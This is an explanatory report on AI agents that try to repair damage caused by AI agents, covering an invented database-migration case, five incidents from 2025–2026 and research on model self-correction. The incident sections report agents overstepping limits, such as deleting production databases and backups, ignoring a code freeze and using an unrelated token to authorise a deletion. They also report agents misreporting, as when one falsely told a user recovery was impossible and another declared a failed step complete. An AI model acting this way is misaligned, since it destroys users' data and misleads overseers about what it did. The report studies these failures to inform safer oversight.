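# When the system repairing an AI agent's mistake is another AI agent

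## What does it mean for one AI agent to repair another's mistake?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let its output change files, databases and running services. A person sets a goal, and the model writes a command. A surrounding program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. This repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) use "agentic" only for systems that keep track of their state from step to step, choose their own tools and carry out multi-step plans, possibly with a human approving some of the steps.

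Companies use AI agents to write code, move data and change cloud settings. When some of that work goes wrong, they often use an AI agent to find and fix the problem too. The acting agent is the one whose action caused the damage. The repairing agent diagnoses the damage and tries to undo or fix it, and it may be the acting agent itself. The worry is that whatever caused the acting agent's mistake may also cause the repairing agent to make one, and that the repairing agent is working on a system that is already damaged.

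A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the logs it has read and its own earlier output. Its next command depends only on this text and what it learned in training. The window is nearly empty when a session starts and fills with a record of the work, including any mistakes.

### A dropped column

In an invented case, an agent is migrating an online shop's customer table to a new layout. The old table has two address columns, `address` and `ship_to`. The agent mistakes `ship_to` for a duplicate of `address` and drops it. But `address` holds the billing address, and many customers have their parcels sent somewhere else. The migration finishes without an error message. An hour later, the warehouse software, which reads `ship_to`, begins to fail.

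The last backup dates from the night before. Restoring it would bring back every delivery address and wipe out the day's orders. The alternative is to rebuild the column from the shop's logs, which record each address as the customer typed it. That would save the orders, but the logs go back only so far, and customers who last entered an address before then would end up with a blank. (An experienced engineer would probably load the backup into a second database and copy the one column across. Assume that the repairing agent has no permission to create a second database.)

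Dropped columns are a common problem. In *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines*, Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026) sort the failures of data systems into six recurring classes, one of which is columns that somebody renamed, retyped, dropped or added, often without telling anyone. They also point out that the visible symptom usually appears several steps away from the cause, as it does in the shop, where a fault in the migration sets off an alarm in the warehouse.

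### The five steps of a repair

A repair has five stages: detection, diagnosis, choice of a remedy, action and verification. Engineers often divide the process further. Eshun and colleagues count eight stages, adding the sorting of alerts, an approval gate and the recording of lessons afterwards. The five stages used here are enough to show where a repair goes wrong.

Detection is the moment when a monitor, a test or an angry customer reveals that something is broken. In the shop, detection comes an hour late because every command in the migration succeeded, so nothing triggered an alarm.

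Diagnosis means working back from the symptom. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run online services, distinguishes the fault (a condition that can produce wrong behaviour) from the error (the wrong internal state that results) and the failure (the service no longer doing what it should). It defines the root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on. In the shop's case, the failure is a warehouse that cannot ship, the error is a missing column, and the fault is a migration rule that treats two kinds of address as one. If the repairing agent stops at the failure, it may restart the warehouse software, which achieves nothing. If it stops at the error, it may restore the column but leave the rule in place, and the next run of the migration will drop the column again.

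Choosing a remedy requires facts that a correct diagnosis does not supply, such as how many orders came in today, whether the payment provider has a copy of them, and how far back the logs go. An agent can fully understand what happened to `ship_to` and still choose a less efficient way to recover it.

The agent then acts, which is the first step that changes anything. Before this point, a wrong answer only wastes time. Zhao and colleagues note that an operational action alters both the system and the evidence available for later decisions. For example, once the agent has restored the backup over the live database, the day's orders are gone, and so are the traces in the database of what the migration did.

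Verification means checking that the service has recovered, which is a stricter test than checking that the repair command ran. Zhao and colleagues describe a payment service whose new release slowly fills the memory. Restarting the service speeds it up for a while but doesn't remove the cause. Rolling back the release does, but they count the recovery as complete only when the service meets its targets again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state. For the shop, verification would mean checking that a sample of rebuilt addresses matches where the courier delivered, because the existence of a `ship_to` column proves very little.

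### Who does the repair

In the simplest arrangement, the agent that made the mistake repairs it in the same session. An operator or an alarm adds a report of the failure to the context window, and the model continues from there. The context still contains every command and result, including the passage in which the model concluded that `ship_to` was redundant.

A new session of the same model has the same training but starts without that passage. It may then be given nothing about the earlier work, a summary, or the full record. A session given the full record is close to a continuation of the old one, so how "fresh" a session is depends on how much it receives.

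A different model has also been trained differently, but outsiders can't easily tell how differently. Developers train on much of the same public text and code, so a second company's model may have learned the same habits.

All of these differ from a rollback, which returns a system to a saved earlier state by a fixed procedure and needs no model. For example, a script could restore last night's backup as soon as a check on the migrated table failed. The procedure cannot misdiagnose the fault because it makes no diagnosis. However, it discards every change since the saved state, including the good ones, and it cannot reverse anything the backup doesn't cover, such as the delivery of a parcel to the wrong house. If a script decides by a fixed rule that a rollback is the right remedy, no model is involved, but if a repairing agent decides, a model carries out the first three steps and only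 the action is mechanical. Eshun and colleagues recommend a division of labour along these lines, with fixed rules for known failures and language models for incidents whose diagnosis takes reasoning about the context.

### What the two agents can share

Two agents have correlated failures when they fail on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose each agent misses one fault in ten. If their misses are independent, about one fault in a hundred will get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, one in ten will get past both, and the second agent will catch nothing that the first missed. An acting agent and a repairing agent can have correlated failures because they share training, evidence, or permissions.

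First, a repairing agent with the same training as the agent that made the mistake may share its blind spots, which are errors a model regularly fails to notice. A model that read `ship_to` as a copy of `address` during the migration may read it the same way during the repair. It would then "fix" the warehouse software by pointing it at `address`. The alarm would stop and the verification step would pass, but parcels would go to people's billing addresses. The blind spot does more damage in the repair than it did in the migration because nothing is visibly broken anymore.

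Shared evidence can produce the same outcome even when the two models are unrelated. If the shop's documentation is out of date and lists `ship_to` as obsolete, any agent that trusts it will go wrong. The acting agent may also supply the misleading evidence, for example by writing in its handover summary that the migration "removed one redundant column". Zhao and colleagues warn of a slower version, in which an incorrect diagnosis enters the store of past incidents and a later agent retrieves it as support for a new diagnosis.

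Permissions work differently because they determine what an agent can do regardless of what it has understood. If neither agent can read the courier's records, neither can check an address against a real delivery. If both can overwrite the database and delete its backups, a mistaken repair can destroy data that the mistaken migration left intact. The acting agent may also still have write access during the repair and run the migration again. STRATUS is a research system in which some agents only read and a separate agent makes repairs that it can undo. It guards against making things worse, but Zhao and colleagues explain that this guarantee depends on several assumptions, including exclusive write access.

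| Who repairs | Training | Evidence | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting agent, same session | Same | Same, including its own earlier reasoning | Same |
| New session of the same model | Same | Depends on the handover and on which sources it reads | Same unless the operator changes them |
| Different model | Different, to an unknown degree | Depends on the handover and on which sources it reads | Same unless the operator changes them |
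| Rollback by a fixed procedure | None | Only the check that triggers it | Those of the script |

An operator who swaps in another company's model but gives it the same summary, documentation and password changes only the first column, and so removes one of three sources of correlated failure. Zhao and colleagues hold that several agents are worth having when their data, tools, permissions or validation duties differ, and they advise against "several agents that share the same context and failure mode". Their list of useful differences does not include the model. They also remark that consensus dampens correlated error without removing it in mABC, a system in which a panel of agents votes on the cause of a failure. These judgements come from reading about other people's systems, and they leave open how much changing the model helps.

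### How far companies have handed repair to agents

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers from 2020 to 2024 and wrote that automated remediation built on earlier deep-learning methods did little more than sort incidents and recommend solutions. Published research has advanced only modestly since then. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models, with a search that ran to August 2026. Fourteen gave advice, six investigated with read-only access, and two could change a live system. One of the two is STRATUS, which its developers tested on interactive benchmarks. The other, Nissist, carries out only the actions that its software supports and passes the rest to an engineer. Its evidence is a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. Neither system was tested in a controlled comparison in production.

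Commercial products go further, at least according to their vendors' documentation, which Eshun and colleagues used to compare eight of them as of mid-2026. IBM's Databand only diagnoses problems. Databricks' Genie ZeroOps, then in preview, tests a proposed fix on a cloned copy of the data and applies it once a user approves. ServiceNow's agents investigate incidents and carry out the remedy themselves. Agents in software security are more autonomous still. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, reports that by November 2026 agents were patching real software and checking their own patches without human intervention, and that in one production pipeline, OpenAI's Defense Factory, 0.53% of fixes were rolled back. That rate is impressive, but it is for a related kind of repair. A patch can be tested before anyone depends on it, whereas the shop already depends on its database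 while an agent repairs it.

Estimates of how many firms use agents this way vary widely. In Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), a survey of people who keep online services running, 18% said their organisation had already implemented AI agents of any kind, and another 38% planned to within a year. Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) puts the share using agents for IT operations and software delivery at 72%, but it surveyed only organisations that already had at least one agent project. In a separate survey of large enterprises, which Dynatrace (2026) published in August, half of the reliability engineers used AI for automated incident response, and its effect on the time taken to resolve incidents was smaller than expected. NeuBird AI (2026) found that 74% of executives, but only 39% of engineers, said their organisation was actively using AI to deal with problems such as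 missed alerts and outages. The engineers are probably closer to the truth. Catchpoint, Dynatrace and NeuBird AI all sell products in this market, and none of their figures separates out cases where an agent caused the damage.

The surveys are more consistent about where people want a human involved, which is just before the AI acts. Grafana Labs (2026) found that 91% of respondents saw value in AI help with finding root causes. The share fell to 77% for autonomous actions, and 15% did not yet trust AI to act on their behalf. In PagerDuty's *Announcing the 2026 State of AI-First Operations Report* (2026), 44% of organisations required human involvement when AI repairs a system that customers use, 43% required it for coordinating the response across teams, and 42% for updating customers and stakeholders. More than half did not report such a requirement even for customer-facing repairs.

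Reluctance to let AI act alone is more common than firm rules against it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, reported an October survey in which 90% of companies wanted to move towards autonomous operations within two years, but 77% said their own organisation hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. Only 19% of their IT operations were automated. Some firms may be pulling back. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that in July 2026, 75% of firms deploying autonomous agents let them make certain production changes on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56%, though the drop may be partly due to who answered. Even the lower figure means that at many of these firms an agent could soon restore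 the shop's backup, or decide against it, before any human had looked.

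## What happened in the incidents where agents tried to repair damage?

Public accounts of five incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 are detailed enough to trace both the damage and the repair. In two of them, at Replit and in Google's Gemini CLI, an agent caused damage and then failed to repair it. In the other three, at DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and Amazon, the harmful act seems to have been a repair. No account mentions a separate repairing agent. Wherever an agent worked on a repair, it was the acting agent, so the cases are direct evidence about self-repair but only indirect evidence about repair by a second model.

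### Damage the agent could not undo

Replit sells a service in which an AI agent builds and runs an app from instructions in plain English. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been building an app with it for nine days when the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it, by his count, eleven times in capital letters.

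The first fault is hard to identify. The agent had direct access to the live database during development, and it ran the destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, admitted to "panicking" at the empty results. The deletion may therefore have been a botched response to a problem the agent inferred from those results, but the only evidence of that motive is the agent's later explanation.

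Lemkin then relied on the agent for the diagnosis. It told him that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases, according to the posts collected in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He ran the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack cites reports that he had reversed the damage within a couple of hours. The agent never attempted a repair itself, but if Lemkin had followed its advice, he would have given up on data that was still recoverable.

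The agent's ignorance of the product would explain much of this. Replit's quick-start documentation, which The Stack quotes, lists "any database changes" among the things that a rollback reverts. But the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback, according to SaaStr, and Replit has since given it that access. The wrong diagnosis therefore looks more like the result of missing evidence than a blind spot, and another company's model without that documentation could have made the same mistake. The missing documentation doesn't explain why the agent claimed to have destroyed all the versions instead of admitting that it didn't know.

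Gemini CLI is a Google agent that runs commands on the user's computer. That same month Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying it out, asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. The published accounts rest on his write-up and the transcript he posted. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) recounts that the command to create the subfolder failed, and the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file instead, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, leaving only the last. Vanlightly's *Remediation* adds that the agent then listed the original folder, found it empty and declared the step complete. This check could not have detected the failure, because a successful move would also have left the folder empty.

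Gupta noticed that his files were missing and asked the agent to reverse the move. The agent looked for them in the folder it had never created, couldn't find them, and told him it had lost his data. The files were not restored. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* reports that all but one were lost.

Vanlightly argues from these two incidents that the failures that lead an agent to cause damage also undermine its attempts to repair it, and that recovery may have to be handled outside the agent. The Gemini CLI incident fits this argument well, because the agent's context window recorded the moves as successful and its search for the files started from that record. A new session with no knowledge of the earlier work would probably have looked at the disk first, found a single oddly named file and reached the right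 diagnosis sooner, but the other files would still have been gone. The Replit incident fits less well, since a missing manual is enough to explain most of the bad advice.

### Repairs that did the damage

The clearest case of a harmful repair happened on 26 February 2026 at DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, wrote in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he had set Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on a new website that would share its cloud setup with the course platform. The agent had advised him to keep the two apart. It used Terraform, which builds cloud infrastructure from a written description and lists what it has built in a "state file". Grigorev had left the state file on his old laptop, so Terraform had no record of the existing system and began to build a second copy.

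Grigorev stopped the agent and asked why it was creating so many resources. The agent correctly explained that Terraform had no record of any existing resources. The repair he asked for was also reasonable. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled telling the agent to leave production alone, delete only the new duplicates and show him the list first.

The agent started removing the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev copied over an archive containing the old state file and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, replacing the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. When some of the duplicates would not delete, the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes everything listed in the state file, saying this would be cleaner. Grigorev let it run. Because the state file now listed the production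 system, the command deleted the course platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups.

Support staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found a snapshot (a saved copy of the data) that Grigorev could not see and returned it to his account 24 hours after the deletion. One of the recovered tables had 1,943,200 rows. He rebuilt the rest with Terraform. The outage lasted a day, and his new support plan adds about 10% to his cloud bill. He doesn't mention any missing coursework, though a snapshot from the usual 2 a.m. backup would not contain anything students submitted later that day.

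The agent's correct diagnosis did not prevent the loss because the state file it relied on changed before the repair, when the agent unpacked the archive. Before that, the same command would have removed only the duplicates. The agent might have caught the swap if it had reread the state file just before running the command. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform and watched the agent run the command, might also have caught it. He blames himself for the loss and has gone back to running every destructive command by hand.

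PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into credentials that did not match. The fault was minor, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that an agent had caused it. Cursor diagnosed the fault alone and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of cloud storage. It looked for an access token that would allow the deletion, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. The volume held the production database, which was gone within nine seconds, along with its backups.

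So the deletion was itself an attempted repair. The agent's later explanation supports this reading, and so does the order of events, since the agent hit a credential error, then searched for a token, then deleted the volume. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab also describes the deletion as a step towards fixing something else, though he may be relying on Crane's post. Developers sometimes fix a password mismatch on a test system by wiping the volume and starting again, because some databases store their password there when they first start. If the agent was following that habit, which is only a guess, it applied a workable fix to the wrong volume.

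Crane first restored the service from a three-month-old backup. That Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and he spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the missing data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* quotes Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery, and Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS has all its data again. The deletion still caused a few days of disruption and a lot of manual work.

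The Amazon case is the least certain of the five. In December 2025 an outage hit Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending, in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour interruption followed, according to summaries in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

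It is not publicly known what, if anything, was wrong with the environment beforehand. The best clue is a senior AWS employee's remark about this outage and a second one: "The engineers let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention." By that description, Kiro was making a repair, but the employee was describing both outages together and didn't identify the issue in either.

Amazon disputes the story and attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and calls the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting.

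The two accounts are more compatible than they sound, because permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, while the newspaper's sources were describing why it did. Amazon did not deny the deletion in its statement, but it also did not explain how the service came back or whether Kiro's plan to recreate the environment helped. Amazon received no customer enquiries about the interruption.

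### The PocketOS "confession"

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the rules it had broken, including one against guessing and one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. Trade publications quoted the reply at length, including Computing in *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The reply is so fluent and unsparing that readers could easily treat it as a diagnosis.

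However, by that point the agent's context window held the rules, the command, the outcome and a question about what had gone wrong. The agent could write a convincing apology from these, whether or not it described what led to the command. Parts of the apology can be checked. Crane found that the rules it quoted were consistent with Cursor's and his own, and a session log would show whether the agent had looked anything up before deleting the volume. But the most important claim for a diagnosis is that the agent "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, which a log can confirm only if the agent wrote down the guess at the time.

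An agent's confession can be far from the facts. Replit's agent told Lemkin, "I destroyed months of work in seconds", but a rollback then restored the work. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) provides some experimental evidence. It tested six models on judging an author's age, then revealed the answer and collected their explanations. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114. In blind sessions, the same model had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence. Judging an author's age is very different from running a database, but the result is a reason not to take a good confession as a sign of good self-knowledge.

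The PocketOS confession also left out most of what made the mistake so damaging. According to Abdelwahab, the token gave access to the whole account, and a deletion sent by command took effect at once, while the same deletion from Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. The command also made the backups look unavailable. Anyone who took the confession as the full diagnosis would have written stricter rules for the agent but left a token on the disk that could still delete everything.

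### How the five compare

| Incident | First fault | Who diagnosed it | What the attempted repair did | What restored service | What was lost | Repair and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent deleted the live database | The agent, wrongly | Nothing; the agent advised that recovery was impossible | Lemkin ran the rollback | Some hours; the data came back | Failed diagnosis followed the harm |
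| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Agent missed a failed command and overwrote files | Gupta noticed the loss; the agent misjudged where the files were | Searched a folder that did not exist | Nothing | Every file but one | Failed repair followed the harm |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Agent built duplicates because a state file was missing | The agent, correctly | Deleted the production system and its backups | AWS support returned a hidden snapshot | A day of service | Repair was the harm |
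| PocketOS, April 2026 | Mismatched credentials in a test environment | The agent | Deleted the live database and its backups | An old backup, then Railway's recovery | A few days of disruption; the data came back | Repair was the harm |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Not public | Reportedly the agent | Reportedly deleted the environment | Not public | Reportedly 13 hours of one service in one region | Repair was probably the harm; Amazon blames permissions |

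In all three harmful repairs, the agent deleted something. Deleting a broken part and rebuilding it is ordinary practice in cloud work, where a program can recreate a server from its written description, but the program can't recreate a customer's booking or a student's homework. The agents went wrong in choosing and carrying out the remedy. At DataTalks.Club the diagnosis was right, so a second agent with a better diagnosis would not have saved the database unless it had also checked what the deletion would affect.

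Abdelwahab claims more broadly that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. Only the DataTalks.Club incident clearly fits this description. At PocketOS, the agent seems to have encountered a fault it had not caused, and the recovery attempts at Replit and in Gemini CLI caused no known further damage. Railway also has an interest in drawing attention to the agent's role.

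No agent in these cases recovered any data. When data came back, a person had either restored it from a saved copy or asked a company to do so. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the owner didn't know the copy existed, so luck played a large part. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, another Railway customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that a deletion through this route was permanent. It is unclear from the thread who or what sent the command. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer asked for the same rescue that PocketOS had received. The customer was told that Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of a whole volume, whereas this data had been deleted from inside a working database. Equally bad repairs can therefore end very differently,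 depending on where the deletion happens and perhaps on how much publicity it gets.

### Why successful repairs are hard to find

These five cases show that an agent's repair can be the harmful act, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because they are a sample of stories that spread. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters between an incident and a public database: someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report. A successful repair will usually fail at the first filter. If an agent drops a column and another agent restores it a minute later, there is little harm to detect and nobody writes a post about it. According to the framework, the harms most likely to get through are acute, dramatic and novel, with vocal, English-speaking victims.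 An incident in which a database vanishes in nine seconds and a written confession follows is therefore especially likely to be recorded.

The second filter, recognising AI as the cause, can depend on the company involved. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes internal Amazon documents that cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. CNBC reported that the reference disappeared from the document before a meeting about the outages. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that that incident's cause was unrelated to AI, but outsiders have no way to verify this.

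Even when an incident is recorded, the record may not be updated after the first report. The PocketOS entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss but doesn't mention the recovery, so anyone counting outcomes from it would count PocketOS as a permanent loss. The 30 hours appear to be the time that had passed when Crane wrote his post. The OECD labels the entry's text as AI-generated.

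Larger collections share these problems. Only a very small fraction of incidents reported in the media reach the AI Incident Database, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), and almost all of those come from reports in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large AI companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is more useful for this subject because its 487 records separate actual harm from demonstrations of what an agent could do. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) draws on 547 confirmed failures reported on GitHub and finds that agents tend to prioritize appearing to succeed over executing tasks correctly. The Gemini CLI incident would be a good example of this. But a collection of failures can't show how often repairs work.

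Repairs by a separate agent are even harder to study from outside. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases hold mostly high-level information. Developers and the companies that deploy agents can keep detailed records that outsiders never see. To judge a repair, an investigator needs to know which commands each agent ran and what it had read beforehand. If a second agent has saved a company's database after a first agent damaged it, or destroyed what was left, the evidence is probably in those private records.

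The closest wider evidence concerns recovery mechanisms, such as returning an agent's workspace to a saved state. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined 50 systems for running agents and found 128 public reports of someone using such a mechanism in real work. Recovery failed in 45 and was partial in 54, which leaves at most 29 complete recoveries. The true success rate is probably higher, because people are more likely to report a recovery feature when it fails.

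Session logs avoid some of this bias because they don't depend on anyone deciding to complain. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions. The agents themselves corrected 20.21% of their mistakes in operating the computer, such as wrong file paths and malformed commands. These should be among the easiest mistakes to repair, since the computer often reports them at once. The failed command that led to the loss of Gupta's files was one such mistake, and the agent missed it.

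## Can a model correct its own mistakes?

To correct its own mistake, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the step that caused it, and fix that step. Google's agent didn't notice the problem and carried on after a command had failed. In the invented shop, the warehouse alarm signals the problem, and the harder job is tracing the missing addresses to one line of a migration that produced no error message.

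Researchers mostly study self-correction on maths problems, puzzles and short programs, because they can check the answers. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about agents that repair live systems. Self-correction is "intrinsic" when a model reviews its work without new information. The review can produce a fix, which turns a wrong answer into a right one, or a regression, which does the reverse. Accuracy improves only if fixes outnumber regressions.

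### Early experiments

The early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other models answer questions, criticise their answers and answer again. After two rounds, every model was less accurate on every benchmark it was tested on. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the same problems, because it never revised a correct answer.

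An agent in production has no correct answers to check its work against. An alarm partly makes up for this by showing that something is wrong, but a bad repair can silence the alarm without fixing the problem, as in the shop.

Locating the error seemed to be the main weakness. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 worked solutions by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake in each. GPT-4, the best model tested, picked out the right step (or correctly reported that there was no mistake) 52.9% of the time. Human annotators with no special expertise almost always agreed with one another. When the researchers told PaLM 2 where its mistake was and had it continue from there, it fixed between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. When they gave it a random location instead, it fixed between 5% and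 22%.

Even with the mistake correctly located, redoing the work replaced as many as 11% of the correct answers with wrong ones. This matters more for an accurate model. On one task, Tyen and colleagues calculated that the procedure would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% for a weak model, but lower it from 99% to 92.8% for a strong one.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) makes the related argument that a check can be reliable in general and still be less accurate than the original answer in exactly the cases where the two disagree. Suppose an agent gets 95 of 100 steps right, and its check judges any given step correctly nine times in ten. The check will flag four or five of the five wrong steps, but also nine or ten of the right ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged steps will be right. An alarm shows that the job as a whole has failed, but it barely changes these odds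 for a single step. An agent searching a long session for the step that caused the failure may therefore try to correct several harmless commands as well.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research published up to May 2024. It found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves in general tasks when simply prompted for feedback on their own work. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts that a model can check separately. Self-correction did work when reliable feedback came from outside the model, or when developers had trained the model for it on a large amount of data.

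### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it fails to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and says the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues a reply that already begins with the wrong answer, as if the model had just written it. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

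Tsui measures the gap like this:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on the model's own error ÷ accuracy on the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer in 28% of cases when the error is in its own turn and in 80% when it is in the user's message, the ratio is 0.35 and the blind spot is 0.65. The model misses 65% of the corrections it would have made if the errors had been in a user's message. This is narrower than the general sense of "blind spot" because it excludes errors the model can't correct in either position, so a weak model and a strong one can have the same score.

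The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with errors planted by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with genuine errors from another language model. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On the trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, Sonnet corrected 99.7% of errors when they came from the user but only 42.7% when they were in its own turn, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

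Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot of the 14 models by 89.3% on average. The word doesn't identify the error, so the models must already have had what they needed to correct it. But it does hint that something is wrong, and every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, the problem Huang and colleagues ran into.

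The likely cause is that the training data for chat models contains few answers that go wrong and then recover, because people prefer polished answers. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in the example answers that developers use to train models. The median answer had none in the sets for ordinary chat models, while the medians were 30 and 170 in two large sets written by reasoning models.

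Tsui tested this explanation by training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths, yet the model improved on maths problems, so it had probably picked up a habit of rechecking. The 76% figure slightly overstates the improvement, because the gap also narrows when accuracy on the user's errors falls, as it did in two of the three parts of the benchmark. But most of the gain came from the model correcting more of its own errors. On school maths, the share it corrected rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

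Tsui also recorded the models' activations, the long lists of numbers they produce as they process text, at the last word of each error. Tsui then averaged the difference between errors in the model's own turn and the same errors in the user's turn. Subtracting this average while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own turn moved its activations towards those it has when the error is in the user's turn. Its corrections on school maths rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size made no difference. So a model's internal record of whose turn it is affects whether it corrects an error. It isn't the only factor, because the same model corrected 65.2% of the user's errors, and "Wait" increased corrections while hardly moving the activations in this direction. The experiment also covered only two small models.

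These results are encouraging for repair. If agents mostly fail to use knowledge they already have, a one-word prompt or a review in a new session might recover much of it.

### Mistakes the model made itself

The evidence is much less encouraging for errors that the models made naturally. Tsui showed each of three small open models its own mistakes on maths and factual questions as if a user had written them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.

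The blind spot formula isn't useful here, because these are by definition all errors that the models left uncorrected in their own turn. The models knew enough to catch at least 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For the rest, the test doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it for some reason unrelated to whose turn it was.

The drop is easiest to see in the two models that took every part of the test. All of these figures are for errors presented as the user's:

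| Error | Caught by Qwen2.5-7B | Caught by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by GPT-4.1 in school maths | 89.5% | 65.2% |
| Made by another language model in harder maths | 57.6% | 18.1% |
| Made by the model itself in maths | 6.4% | 9.9% |

The rows use different problems, so difficulty explains some of the drop. It probably doesn't explain most of the drop, since leaving out the olympiad-level problems raised the figure in the bottom row to only about 12% for both models.

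A better explanation is that a planted error can be in a problem the model finds easy, so the model can catch it by solving the problem again and comparing the answers. Its natural errors all come from problems it got wrong. If it solves one of those again, it may well repeat the mistake, and comparing the answers won't reveal the error. Telling the shop's agent that a colleague wrote the migration would help little if the agent still read `ship_to` as a copy of `address`.

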